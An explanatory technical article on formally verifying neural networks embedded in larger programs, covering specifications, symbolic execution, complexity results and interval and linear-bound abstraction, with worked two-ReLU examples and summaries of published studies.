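# Verifying learned components inside larger AI agent software systems

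## What does it mean to verify a learned component inside a larger program?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system does what its designers require. Chip designers use it routinely, and software engineers use it to find bugs and security flaws in hand-written code. Many newer systems also contain a *learned component*, a trained neural network that other software calls and whose behaviour comes from weights fitted to data. For example, a vehicle controller may call a neural network to detect whether there is a car ahead, and an assistant may call a language model to choose its next step. The conventional code that prepares the component's input, calls it and acts on its output is the *host program*. Verifying a learned component inside a larger program means proving a statement about how the component and host program behave together, for instance that the car never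 hits the vehicle in front.

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces proofs about programs back to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short factorial routine always stops and returns the right number. Turing split the program into single instructions, proved a small claim about each, and combined the claims. He could do this because mathematics already defines the factorial. There is no such definition of recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi, which is why people train networks to do these things. Proofs about learned components therefore establish only particular properties that somebody can write down exactly, such as a limit on a robot's speed.

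### Networks and specifications

A neural network computes a function from a list of real numbers to another list of real numbers. In a *feedforward* network the numbers pass through a sequence of layers in one direction, without loops, so the network is a composition of simple functions. A typical layer has two steps. The first is affine: it multiplies the inputs by fixed weights and adds constants. The second applies an activation function to each result, very often the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU:

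ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The unit returns 0 for a negative number and leaves any other number unchanged. If a layer computes 2x + 1 and passes the result to a ReLU, the whole function is max(0, 2x + 1), which gives 7 for x = 3 and 0 for x = −2. A network with one hidden layer has the form

f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and training has fixed all four. Nothing here goes beyond multiplication, addition and a comparison with zero. Still, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, describe checking even one input-output property of a given network as potentially very hard, and the path-by-path methods that work on ordinary code run into trouble quickly.

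A *specification* is a precise statement of what must hold. For a network f, it usually has a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output, and it holds if Q(f(x)) is true for every input x that satisfies P. One much-studied network advises an aircraft how to steer away from an intruder. It scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. One of its specifications, as Albarghouthi presents it, requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 whenever the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the aircraft is fast. A *counterexample* is an input that satisfies the precondition but produces an output that violates the postcondition. For the program r = x + 1, with precondition x ≤ 0.1 and postcondition r ≤ 1, x = 0.1 is a counterexample because it gives r = 1.1.

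Researchers have agreed on common file formats, ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the specification, and hold a yearly contest for neural network verification tools. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

A verification tool may report that the property holds, that it fails, or that the tool could not decide. The tool is *sound* if it never reports that an unsafe system is safe. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always decides. Soundness alone is not enough, since a tool that always returns "unknown" is sound. A sound tool is useful if it can often prove that the property holds, and most of the faster ones do this with an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every possible behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones.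 Suppose X is the set of states that a system can really reach, D is the set of dangerous states, and S is a larger set that contains X and has a simple shape, the simplest being an interval. If S and D do not overlap, neither do X and D, so the system is safe. The soundness theorem in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) rests on this argument, and it holds even if the user stops the computation early, because the unfinished estimate already contains X. If S and D do overlap, the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system can never reach, in which case the tool raises a false alarm.

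### Control stacks and language-model agents

Most cases come from two kinds of system. The older is the control stack, a chain from sensor to network to controller to physical plant (the machine under control). *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) studies an emergency braking system of this kind. A camera photographs the road, a neural network classifies the picture as showing a vehicle or not, and a controller combines that answer with speed and distance to choose between cruising, warning the driver and braking. The car's movement then changes the next picture. A system like this, in which the network's output affects its next input, is called a *closed loop*. The requirement is simply that the distance to the obstacle always stays above zero, but the space of possible inputs is enormous. A colour picture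 of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power 1,800,000 different values.

In an agent built on a language model, the host program assembles a prompt from the user's request and any documents the task involves, and the model returns more text. A parser converts that text into a structured call, such as an instruction to make a payment with a recipient and an amount. The host program executes the call and puts the result into the next prompt. A postcondition for free text is very hard to write, but one for the structured call is easier. *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes restricting the model's output with a grammar and then checking, from the grammar, that every call it permits fits the format the tool accepts. This check covers only the form of the call, so a well-formed payment can still go to the wrong account. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026)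 instead provides a guarantee about the host program. Its machine-checked theorems about the interpreter that calls the model limit where information may flow, and they apply to every agent written in the calculus. Neither approach requires a claim about what happens inside the model.

Both kinds of system fit a general scheme from *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016). A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and must determine whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. The car's environment includes the road and other traffic, while the agent's includes the user and the web pages and tool replies it reads, some of which an attacker may have written.

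### Component properties and system properties

A *component property* is a claim about the network alone, for example that a classifier is *robust*, meaning that a small change to a picture does not change its label. A *system property* is a claim about what the whole system does. Seshia and colleagues argue that the system property is often easier to write. Nobody has an exact specification for a module that tells humans from other objects, but "keep at least this far from any object" can be written in one line without mentioning the network. They suggest that a formal specification of the component may even be unnecessary. Most tools still prove component properties, however, which establish less about the system than one might expect.

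Dreossi and colleagues simulated a car's braking system with a hypothetical classifier that is always right, and the car still crashed from some starting conditions. The braking controller uses the classifier only for obstacles more than 30 metres away and uses radar for closer ones. If the car starts 4.88 metres behind a stationary vehicle at any speed from 4 to 40 miles per hour, it hits the vehicle whatever the classifier returns. Proving that the classifier is robust, or has any other property, therefore could not prevent these crashes.

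A car can also be unsafe because of how the host program uses the network's output. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for perception results that score very well on the usual quality measures but still make the planner, the host code that picks the car's path, break a driving rule. Their search first hides another vehicle from the planner for just long enough to cause a collision. It then restores as many correct detections as it can while the collision still happens. They found such failures for two planners across five simulated driving scenarios. The failures were isolated points among the planner's possible inputs, so random tests would probably miss them. A proof is stronger than a high average score, but a proof of the wrong postcondition would allow the same kind of failure, since the planner may depend on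 something that the postcondition doesn't mention.

The crash of an Uber test car shows that a system can fail in the interaction between its parts even when the claim "the network detects the pedestrian" is true. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the perception system detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the collision, but its label for her kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", and the planning software never produced a reasonable plan to avoid her.

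A system can also stay safe when its network errs. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested published attacks that use printed patches to hide stop signs from object detectors. Against the detector alone, the attacks succeeded up to 71.2% of the time, and about 45% on average across five pairings of attack and detector. The team then fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with a complete driving stack. In ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, the car never crossed the stop line. It stopped because the host program includes a tracker, which keeps a record of objects from frame to frame, and the tracker always picked up the sign before the car reached the last point at which it could brake in time. At 30 miles per hour that point is around 15 metres from the line, and under one of the attacks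 the detector still recognized the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

Ten runs per speed is a small sample, and the result holds only for the attacks tested. When Wang and colleagues designed a new attack that took braking distance into account, the violation rate rose by around 70%. The claim that a host program tolerates certain errors also needs proof.

A few metres can determine whether a classifier's mistake is harmless or fatal. In the braking study, failing to detect a vehicle led to a crash when the car started 40 metres away at 25 miles per hour, but not when it started 45 metres away at the same speed. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception software, points out that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close to the car and benign when it is far away, and counts only hazardous errors against the component. Dolcetti, Arceri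 and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, hold that a system is safe only if all its components and their interactions are safe. Read literally, that rule is too strict, because it would rule out the car that stopped at every sign. It makes sense if a "safe" component is one that does what the host program needs from it.

A *contract* states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. For the braking system, part of the contract might be that the classifier reports a vehicle whenever it is given a picture of a road with a vehicle between 30 and 60 metres ahead. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain that a complete argument needs three proofs. The first shows that the network has the required property. The second translates that property from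 vectors of numbers into the quantities the program uses, such as speeds and distances. The third shows that the whole program is correct with any component that has the translated property. Most existing tools produce only the first proof.

### Proof, testing and monitoring

Testing runs the system on chosen inputs. It finds real failures and works on systems of any size, but it cannot rule out failures on untested inputs, which is why Dolcetti and colleagues call it necessary and insufficient. In the braking study, Dreossi and colleagues used a sophisticated form of testing to search for crashes and did not expect to prove their absence. A proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition, even if there are infinitely many, but it is only as good as the specification and the models of the system and environment behind it. A *runtime monitor* is code that watches the running system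 and reports or blocks violations of a stated condition. It checks only behavior that actually occurs, but it can respond at the time. In practice, these approaches are combined. Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and sorted them into eight groups, including one for monitoring during operation and several for different kinds of advance proof.

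### A network with two ReLUs

The following network is small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and computes

N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Its first layer forms the two differences and applies a ReLU to each, and its second layer adds the results. With x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.2, the first unit gives 0.7, the second gives 0, and N is 0.7. The host program calls the network and uses its answer in two lines:

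```
t = 1.5 - N(x1, x2)
assert t >= 0
```

An assertion is a condition that must be true whenever the program reaches it. The system property is that this assertion never fails. The matching component property is that N(x1, x2) ≤ 1.5 for all inputs between 0 and 1. This guarantees the system property as long as the host program never passes the network a value outside that range.

The assertion is true. If x1 is larger, the first unit returns x1 − x2 and the second returns 0. If x2 is larger, the first returns 0 and the second returns x2 − x1. If the inputs are equal, both return 0. So N equals |x1 − x2|, which cannot exceed 1, and t cannot fall below 0.5. This proof depends on a person noticing that the formula is an absolute value. A tool starts with the weights, the two ReLUs and the two lines of code, and a trained network with thousands of units will rarely simplify to such a familiar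 formula. A tool therefore needs a way to prove the assertion without that insight.

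## Why can a network not be checked path by path like ordinary code?

A tool can often check ordinary code one path through its branches at a time. The standard method is *symbolic execution*, in which the tool runs the program on symbols that stand for any input instead of on particular numbers. At each branch, it follows both directions and records the conditions the inputs must satisfy to take each one. The conditions along one path together form its *path condition*. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, then determines whether any input meets the path condition. If none does, the path is infeasible and the tool drops it.

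Wen, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Constraint Solving with Deep Learning for Symbolic Execution*, illustrate the method with a short function of two integers. A similar function, with other names and slightly different arithmetic, is:

```
if speed > limit:
    if limit > 0: speed = speed + limit
    else:         speed = limit - speed
else:
    if speed > 0: limit = limit + speed
    else:         limit = limit - speed
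```

Let S and L be the starting values of speed and limit. The first test splits the analysis into S > L and S ≤ L, and a second test splits each of these again, which gives four paths, all feasible. Suppose the specification requires speed to be positive at the end. On the path where S > L and L > 0, the final speed is S + L, so the tool uses the solver to look for numbers with S > L, L > 0 and S + L ≤ 0. None exist, so the path is safe. On the path where S > L and L ≤ 0, the final speed is L − S. The solver returns the counterexample S = 1 and L = 0, which gives a final speed of −1. If the solver had found no violation on any of the four paths, the tool would have proved the specification for every input.

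### From ReLUs to if-statements

A ReLU is effectively a branch. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, translate each unit into a loop that computes the weighted sum, followed by an if-statement that tests whether the sum is positive. Each path through the translated program fixes an *activation pattern*, the record of which units are on and which are off. Within a single pattern, each ReLU either always passes its input through or always returns 0, so the network reduces to an affine function. The path condition is then a list of linear inequalities, which solvers handle well.

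The two-ReLU network N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) has four activation patterns. For inputs between 0 and 1, its host program computes t = 1.5 − N and asserts that t is at least 0.

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs with this pattern | N | Smallest t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 > x2 | x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| off | on | x2 > x1 | x2 − x1 | 0.5 |
| off | off | x1 = x2 | 0 | 1.5 |
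| on | on | none | – | – |

Both units can be on only if x1 > x2 and x2 > x1, which is impossible, so the solver rejects that pattern. Both are off only when x1 = x2. The solver confirms that t cannot be negative in any of the three remaining patterns, which proves the assertion without using the fact that N is an absolute value.

Path-by-path analysis therefore works on this network. On larger systems it faces four obstacles: there are too many activation patterns, some activation functions have no branches, running a test through a path reveals little about the network's behavior on that path, and the host program often turns a continuous output into a discrete choice.

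### Too many patterns

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, so 100 ReLUs can have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Checking them all at a billion per second would take around 40 trillion years. Ordinary programs can also have too many paths to list, but each run reaches only the branches on its own path, whereas every input to a network passes through every ReLU.

The number of paths grows further if the host program calls the network in a loop, as a vehicle controller does. Each call multiplies the number of paths by the number of activation patterns, so ten calls to a network with 100 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹. The two-ReLU network, with three feasible patterns, gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths over ten calls if each call can receive any input.

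Most patterns cannot occur in networks with few inputs, for a geometric reason. In a network with two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. A hundred lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, and each piece has one pattern. In general, a single hidden layer of m units on n inputs has at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

such pieces, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from m. With 100 units and ten inputs this comes to about 1.9 × 10¹³. Once there are at least as many inputs as units, it reaches the full 2ᵐ.

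In deeper networks the lines bend, and the maximum number of patterns grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that typical networks stay far below this maximum. They considered networks with at least as many units as inputs and with random weights whose distribution meets certain conditions. For these, they proved that the average number of patterns per unit volume of input space is at most (T × number of units)ⁿ / n!, where n is the number of inputs and T is a constant that doesn't depend directly on depth. They then trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and counted the patterns on flat two-dimensional slices through the input space. The count began near half the square of the number of units, dipped slightly during training and recovered, but never grew exponentially.

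This result helps with a controller that reads two or three sensor values, but much less with pictures. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a two-dimensional slice contains only a tiny part of the input space, and for networks with fewer units than inputs the theorem's bound is again 2 to the power of the number of units. The theorem also concerns averages, while a verifier has to check one particular network.

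*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that even counting a network's pieces, the regions on which it is linear, is intractable in general, including for networks with one hidden layer. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) estimates the number by sampling activation patterns, because listing the regions would take too long.

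Later work recovered part of the path-by-path method by discarding impossible paths early. *Neural Network Verification with DSE* (Böing, Howar and colleagues) translates the network into a program and extends its paths one layer at a time. After each layer, a solver removes the paths that no input can follow, so the tool never has to check their extensions. On a network with 19 ReLUs, listing all 524,288 paths before checking any was infeasible, but filtering layer by layer made the task manageable.

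They also tested a network with 38 ReLUs, which has about 2.7 × 10¹¹ conceivable patterns. Finding all the feasible paths took 15 hours, and checking one property on them took another 5 minutes and 25 seconds. When they gave the whole network to two general-purpose solvers as a single problem, MathSAT needed 43 minutes and Z3 needed more than five days. The decomposition was therefore much slower than MathSAT for a single property, but the list of feasible paths can be reused for every later property of the same network. If other properties took about as long as this one, the method would overtake MathSAT after around 24 of them. Böing and colleagues describe their implementation as very unoptimized, so that might happen sooner, but a network with 38 units is still very small. Most exact tools for larger networks use *branch and bound*, which rules out whole groups of patterns at once by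 bounding the output.

### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Complexity theory makes it unlikely that any algorithm can give exact answers while avoiding the search through patterns. The *reachability problem* for a network is to decide whether some input satisfies a given set of linear constraints while its output satisfies another. If the output constraints describe a violation, any such input is a counterexample. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proved that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks and repaired flaws in earlier proofs.

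A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

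Katz and colleagues had earlier argued that reachability is in NP by guessing an input and running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange point out that this argument does not rule out that the only suitable inputs have an enormous number of digits. They guess the activation pattern instead. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the rest is a *linear program*, a set of linear constraints that computers can solve in polynomial time. The hard part is therefore choosing the pattern, so reachability is solvable in polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) likewise notes that a network without nonlinear activations is easy to verify, since each question about it is a linear program.

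The proof of hardness builds a network out of a logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle has a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Each variable becomes an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A small piece of network computes

clause(x1, x2, x3) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. For "not C" the network feeds in 1 − x instead of x. Adding up the clauses gives the total number of clauses exactly when all of them are true.

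This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but a network accepts any real number. Sälzer and Lange add a second piece for each input:

bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

The function bool(x) = |x − ½| − ½ uses the two ReLUs from the two-ReLU network, with ½ in place of the second input. It is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring every such output to be 0 leaves only true-or-false inputs, and the network can then reach the required total exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast reachability tool would therefore solve 3SAT, an NP-complete problem, just as fast. The version by Katz and colleagues used a slightly different formula that also accepted values in the middle of the range.

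Verification is hard in this sense even for very simple networks. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number. Restricting designers to shallow networks or coarse weights would therefore not remove the problem.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but researchers know of no general way to give a short, easily checked certificate that a network is safe. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives a theorem that deciding whether a network has no counterexamples is coNP-complete for a broad class of ReLU specifications.

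NP-completeness describes the worst case as problems grow, so a particular network may still be easy to verify, and one with 50 units may take seconds. The theorem concerns tools that always decide, so it does not rule out sound tools that sometimes answer "unknown". *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that the hard cases are not rare exceptions that a little noise in the weights would remove. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), brute-force enumeration is essentially the best possible method in terms of how running time grows with the number of inputs. The paper concludes that practical tools need heuristics, special architectures or training methods that make the network easier to verify.

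### Activations without branches

Some networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. Two common ones are

sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)  and  tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid rises gradually from 0 to 1, and tanh from −1 to 1, and neither contains a branch. Symbolic execution of a network that uses only these activation functions therefore finds exactly one path, with an empty path condition. The number of activation patterns is no longer a problem, but the formula for the output now contains many nested exponentials.

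Replacing both ReLUs in the example with tanh gives tanh(x1 − x2) + tanh(x2 − x1). This is always 0, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so the assertion is true. But a solver for linear arithmetic cannot express the question, because its language has no exponentials. Some solvers support nonlinear arithmetic, but *Neuro-Symbolic Execution* (Shen, Ramesh and colleagues, 2018) described that support as still at an early stage.

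The difficulty is theoretical as well as practical. An algorithm can always check a ReLU network eventually by trying every pattern of active and inactive units, but nobody knows whether any algorithm can always check networks that use sigmoid or tanh. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that this question is equivalent to the logician Alfred Tarski's old open problem of whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* still lists the problem as open in 2026.

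The problem can be solved in some restricted or approximate forms. *Verisig* (2018), which covers vehicles and other physical systems with neural network controllers, proves that it is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights. With more layers, the paper shows that the problem becomes decidable if the user loosens every constraint by a small amount δ. A violation found in the loosened problem may fall short of a real one by up to δ, so it can be a false alarm, which is acceptable for many engineering purposes.

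### Covering paths is not covering behaviour

A tool that cannot examine every path might still test as many as possible. Software engineers measure how much of a program their tests reach, and researchers have applied the idea to networks. *Neuron coverage* is the share of units that at least one test turns on. *Concolic testing*, a mixture of concrete and symbolic execution, can raise such measures. The tool runs the program on an ordinary input, records the path condition, changes one of the conditions in it, and uses a solver to find an input that follows the new path.

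Suppose that training had given the first unit of the example twice its weight, so that the network computes 2 · ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). Three tests, (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5), together turn on each unit and exercise all three feasible patterns. The host program's value t is 0.1, 0.8 and 1.5 respectively, so every test passes. Yet the input (1, 0), which follows the same path as the first test, gives t = −0.5 and violates the assertion.

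Full coverage does not prove either ordinary code or a network correct. Testing each branch of ordinary code is still informative, because programmers usually write branches to separate cases that need different treatment. A network's branches instead come from fitting weights to data, and two networks with identical activation patterns can behave very differently because their weights differ.

Gopinath and colleagues tested their tool, DeepCheck, on a network with 784 inputs and four further layers of ten units each. They had trained the network on 60,000 MNIST images, and it classified 92% of images correctly. Building the path condition for even one path could take a long time, so they did not try to explore every path and followed only those taken by ten images, one of each digit. Along a path, the score for each label is a linear expression in the 784 pixels, and its coefficients indicate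 which pixels matter most.

Gopinath and colleagues searched for attacks by letting one pixel vary and holding the others fixed. They used the Z3 solver to look for a value that keeps the activation pattern unchanged but gives the image a different label. All ten images had at least one such pixel; the picture of a 2 had one, and the picture of a 7 had 47. In a picture of a 3, changing a single pixel to black turned the answer into 8. The tool needed 346 attempts to find that pixel when it scanned the pixels in order, but the pixel ranked 21st by importance. When two pixels could vary, the team tried all 741 pairs of the 39 most important pixels in each image, and between 48 and 651 pairs per image produced an attack.

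Each of these altered images turns on exactly the same units as the original. A test set that contains the original therefore gains no coverage from the altered image, although the network classifies the original correctly and the altered image incorrectly. This is strong evidence against treating coverage as a measure of safety, at least for this small network. Coverage can still guide a search for real failures, though a high score at the end does not show that few remain. Gopinath and colleagues mention a concolic testing tool, developed by others at the same time, that aims to meet coverage requirements and also produces adversarial images, which are slightly altered pictures that the network misclassifies.

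DeepCheck has the same limitation as other testing. If it finds no attack on one path, an attack may still exist that switches one unit on or off and so follows a different path.

### Thresholds in the host program

The host program usually compares a network's output with a threshold, as in "if p is above 0.5, brake", rather than using the output directly. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, writes a small classifier as a program in which every ReLU is an if-statement and the last line returns one of two labels depending on whether an output is below 30.

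Such a line adds only one branch, which is negligible compared with 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, but it makes a continuous function discontinuous. Suppose a host program brakes if the two-ReLU network returns more than 0.5. The inputs (0.75, 0.25) give exactly 0.5, so the car does not brake, but it does if the first input is 0.7501. A test at one point therefore cannot guarantee the action at a neighbouring point, however close. Approximate analysis also becomes harder, because a tool that knows only that the output lies between 0.48 and 0.52 has to follow both actions, and the same happens each time the loop repeats.

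A threshold also combines two kinds of constraint. To find out whether the braking code can run, the tool must find an input that satisfies the host program's ordinary constraints and also makes the network return more than 0.5. Shen and colleagues give the example of a web application that uses face recognition before granting access to a sensitive feature. A conventional symbolic execution tool cannot get past the call to the network, so it never analyses the code that follows.

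Their tool, NeuEx, accepts both kinds of constraint. It first uses a conventional solver to find values that satisfy the ordinary constraints, then tests whether those values are consistent with the network. If not, it rules out that combination and tries again. In one example this could take more than 5,000 attempts, so NeuEx changes strategy after a limited number. It converts each ordinary constraint into a penalty that measures how far the constraint is from being true. For a ≤ b, the penalty is max(a − b, 0), which is zero once the constraint holds. NeuEx then adjusts the inputs step by step to reduce the total penalty, much as training adjusts weights. Finally, a conventional solver checks the result.

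Shen and colleagues experimented on networks they had trained to imitate pieces of ordinary code, rather than on deployed networks. They chose code that symbolic execution handles badly, such as complicated loops, and used up to 100,000 sample runs per program. They aimed to find inputs that overflow a buffer, a common security flaw. Their tool, NeuEx, found working exploits for 13 of 14 vulnerable programs from open-source network servers. It took at most two hours, compared with more than five for a specialized symbolic execution tool. In the one failure, the overflow depended on an integer growing too large and wrapping round to a negative value, which the network could not reproduce because it treats integers as real numbers.

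A second experiment covered 82 loops in 73 small programs. NeuEx solved every mixed constraint it received, needing at most three starting points. But the constraints included learned imitations of the code, and on the first attempt its solutions took the actual program to the intended point in only 71 of the 82 cases.

NeuEx works well for finding inputs, because running the program immediately shows whether a proposed input does what it should. It cannot prove safety, because its search reduces a penalty step by step and can get stuck before the penalty reaches zero, so a failed search may have missed a solution. The same risk arises when a network replaces the solver itself. The tool by Wen and colleagues trains a network to predict whether a path condition has a solution, and a wrong "no" would make symbolic execution skip a feasible path and any violation on it. The tool therefore sends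 every "no" to a conventional solver to be checked.

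## How do intervals and other abstractions bound a network's output?

A tool can avoid listing activation patterns by running the network once on a whole set of inputs. This technique, *abstract interpretation*, represents the set with a simple shape from a family called the *abstract domain*. For each layer, the tool computes a new shape that contains every value the layer could produce. The final shape is an over-approximation, which means it may also contain outputs the network can't produce. The specification holds if the whole shape lies inside the set of allowed outputs, but if part of it lies outside, the tool may be raising a false alarm. Albarghouthi describes the technique as executing a network on an infinite set of inputs, and contrasts it with constraint-based methods, which translate the network and its specification into a system of constraints and solve it.

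### Intervals

The simplest domain gives each number a lower and an upper limit. An affine step computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. If each input xᵢ lies in the interval [lᵢ, uᵢ], z is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit:

smallest z = b + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over positive weights) + (sum of wᵢuᵢ over negative weights)

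Swapping the limits gives the largest z. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the rule for it only needs the two ends:

[l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]

The two-ReLU example is N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The host program asserts that t = 1.5 − N is at least 0. The affine rule puts x1 − x2 in [−1, 1], and the ReLU rule reduces that to [0, 1]. The other unit gets the same interval. Adding the two intervals puts N in [0, 2], so t lies in [−0.5, 1.5] and the tool cannot prove the assertion.

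This is a false alarm. N could reach 2 only if x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 were both 1, which is impossible because each is the negative of the other. The intervals bound each difference separately and don't capture how the two are related.

Interval analysis takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, and it also works for activation functions without branches. Like ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so a tool can again apply them to the two ends of an interval. With tanh in place of both ReLUs, the example's true output is always 0. Intervals put it between −1.52 and 1.52, which allows t to be as low as −0.02, so the tool narrowly fails to prove the assertion.

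Intervals can become very wide in deep networks. The width after an affine step is the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If those absolute values add up to 3 for every unit, ten layers can widen an interval by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, unless the ReLUs cut part of it off.

### Splitting the inputs

Smaller input sets give tighter intervals. Splitting each input's range in half in the example produces four boxes, which the tool can analyse separately.

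| x1 | x2 | First unit | Second unit | Largest N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |

Every possible input is in one of the boxes, so N is at most 1 and t is at least 0.5, which proves the assertion with plain intervals. Halving only x1 is just enough to prove it, because both halves give N ≤ 1.5 and therefore t ≥ 0.

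Splitting suits controllers with few inputs. Halving the range of each of the aircraft network's five inputs makes 32 boxes, while doing the same to the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would make about 10²³⁶. Tools therefore use heuristics to choose which inputs to split, as well as shapes that lose less information than boxes.

### Linear bounds

A tool can keep the connection between the two units by bounding each ReLU with a formula in z instead of a fixed number. Suppose interval analysis has shown that z lies in [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and ReLU(z) = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and returns 0. In the remaining case, where l is negative and u is positive, the graph of the ReLU bends at 0. The straight line from its left end, (l, 0), to its right end, (u, u), stays on or above it, so

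ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the example l = −1 and u = 1, and the bound is (z + 1)/2. Applying it to both units gives

N ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, leaving exactly 1, which is also the true maximum. So t ≥ 0.5, which proves the assertion without any splitting.

A *zonotope* also preserves such connections. It writes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. The inputs become x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, so x1 − x2 = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ and x2 − x1 is its exact negative. Affine steps lose nothing. For an undecided ReLU, the tool uses the upper line and a parallel line through the origin, and adds a new symbol for the gap between them. The two units become

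0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25 + 0.25e₃  and  −0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25 + 0.25e₄

Their sum is 0.5 + 0.25e₃ + 0.25e₄, which lies in [0, 1], the exact range of N. But each undecided unit adds a symbol, so the formulas grow with the network.

*Linear bound propagation*, the method used by CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), lets the lower line have a different slope from the upper one. For an undecided unit, ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for any α between 0 and 1. The tool works backwards through the network from the quantity to be bound. To find an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each one that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. It then replaces each z with its affine formula in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and repeats both steps for that layer. When only the inputs remain, it inserts the allowed input values that make the expression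 largest. Each unit's limits l and u come from a similar calculation that starts at that unit.

The choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. If the example subtracted its second unit instead of adding it, the output would simply be x1 − x2, which is at most 1. Linear bound propagation gives

(x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + α(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 + α

This upper bound is exact when α = 0 but twice the true maximum when α = 1. The verification tool α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. Every α in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so the tool remains sound even if it stops adjusting early.

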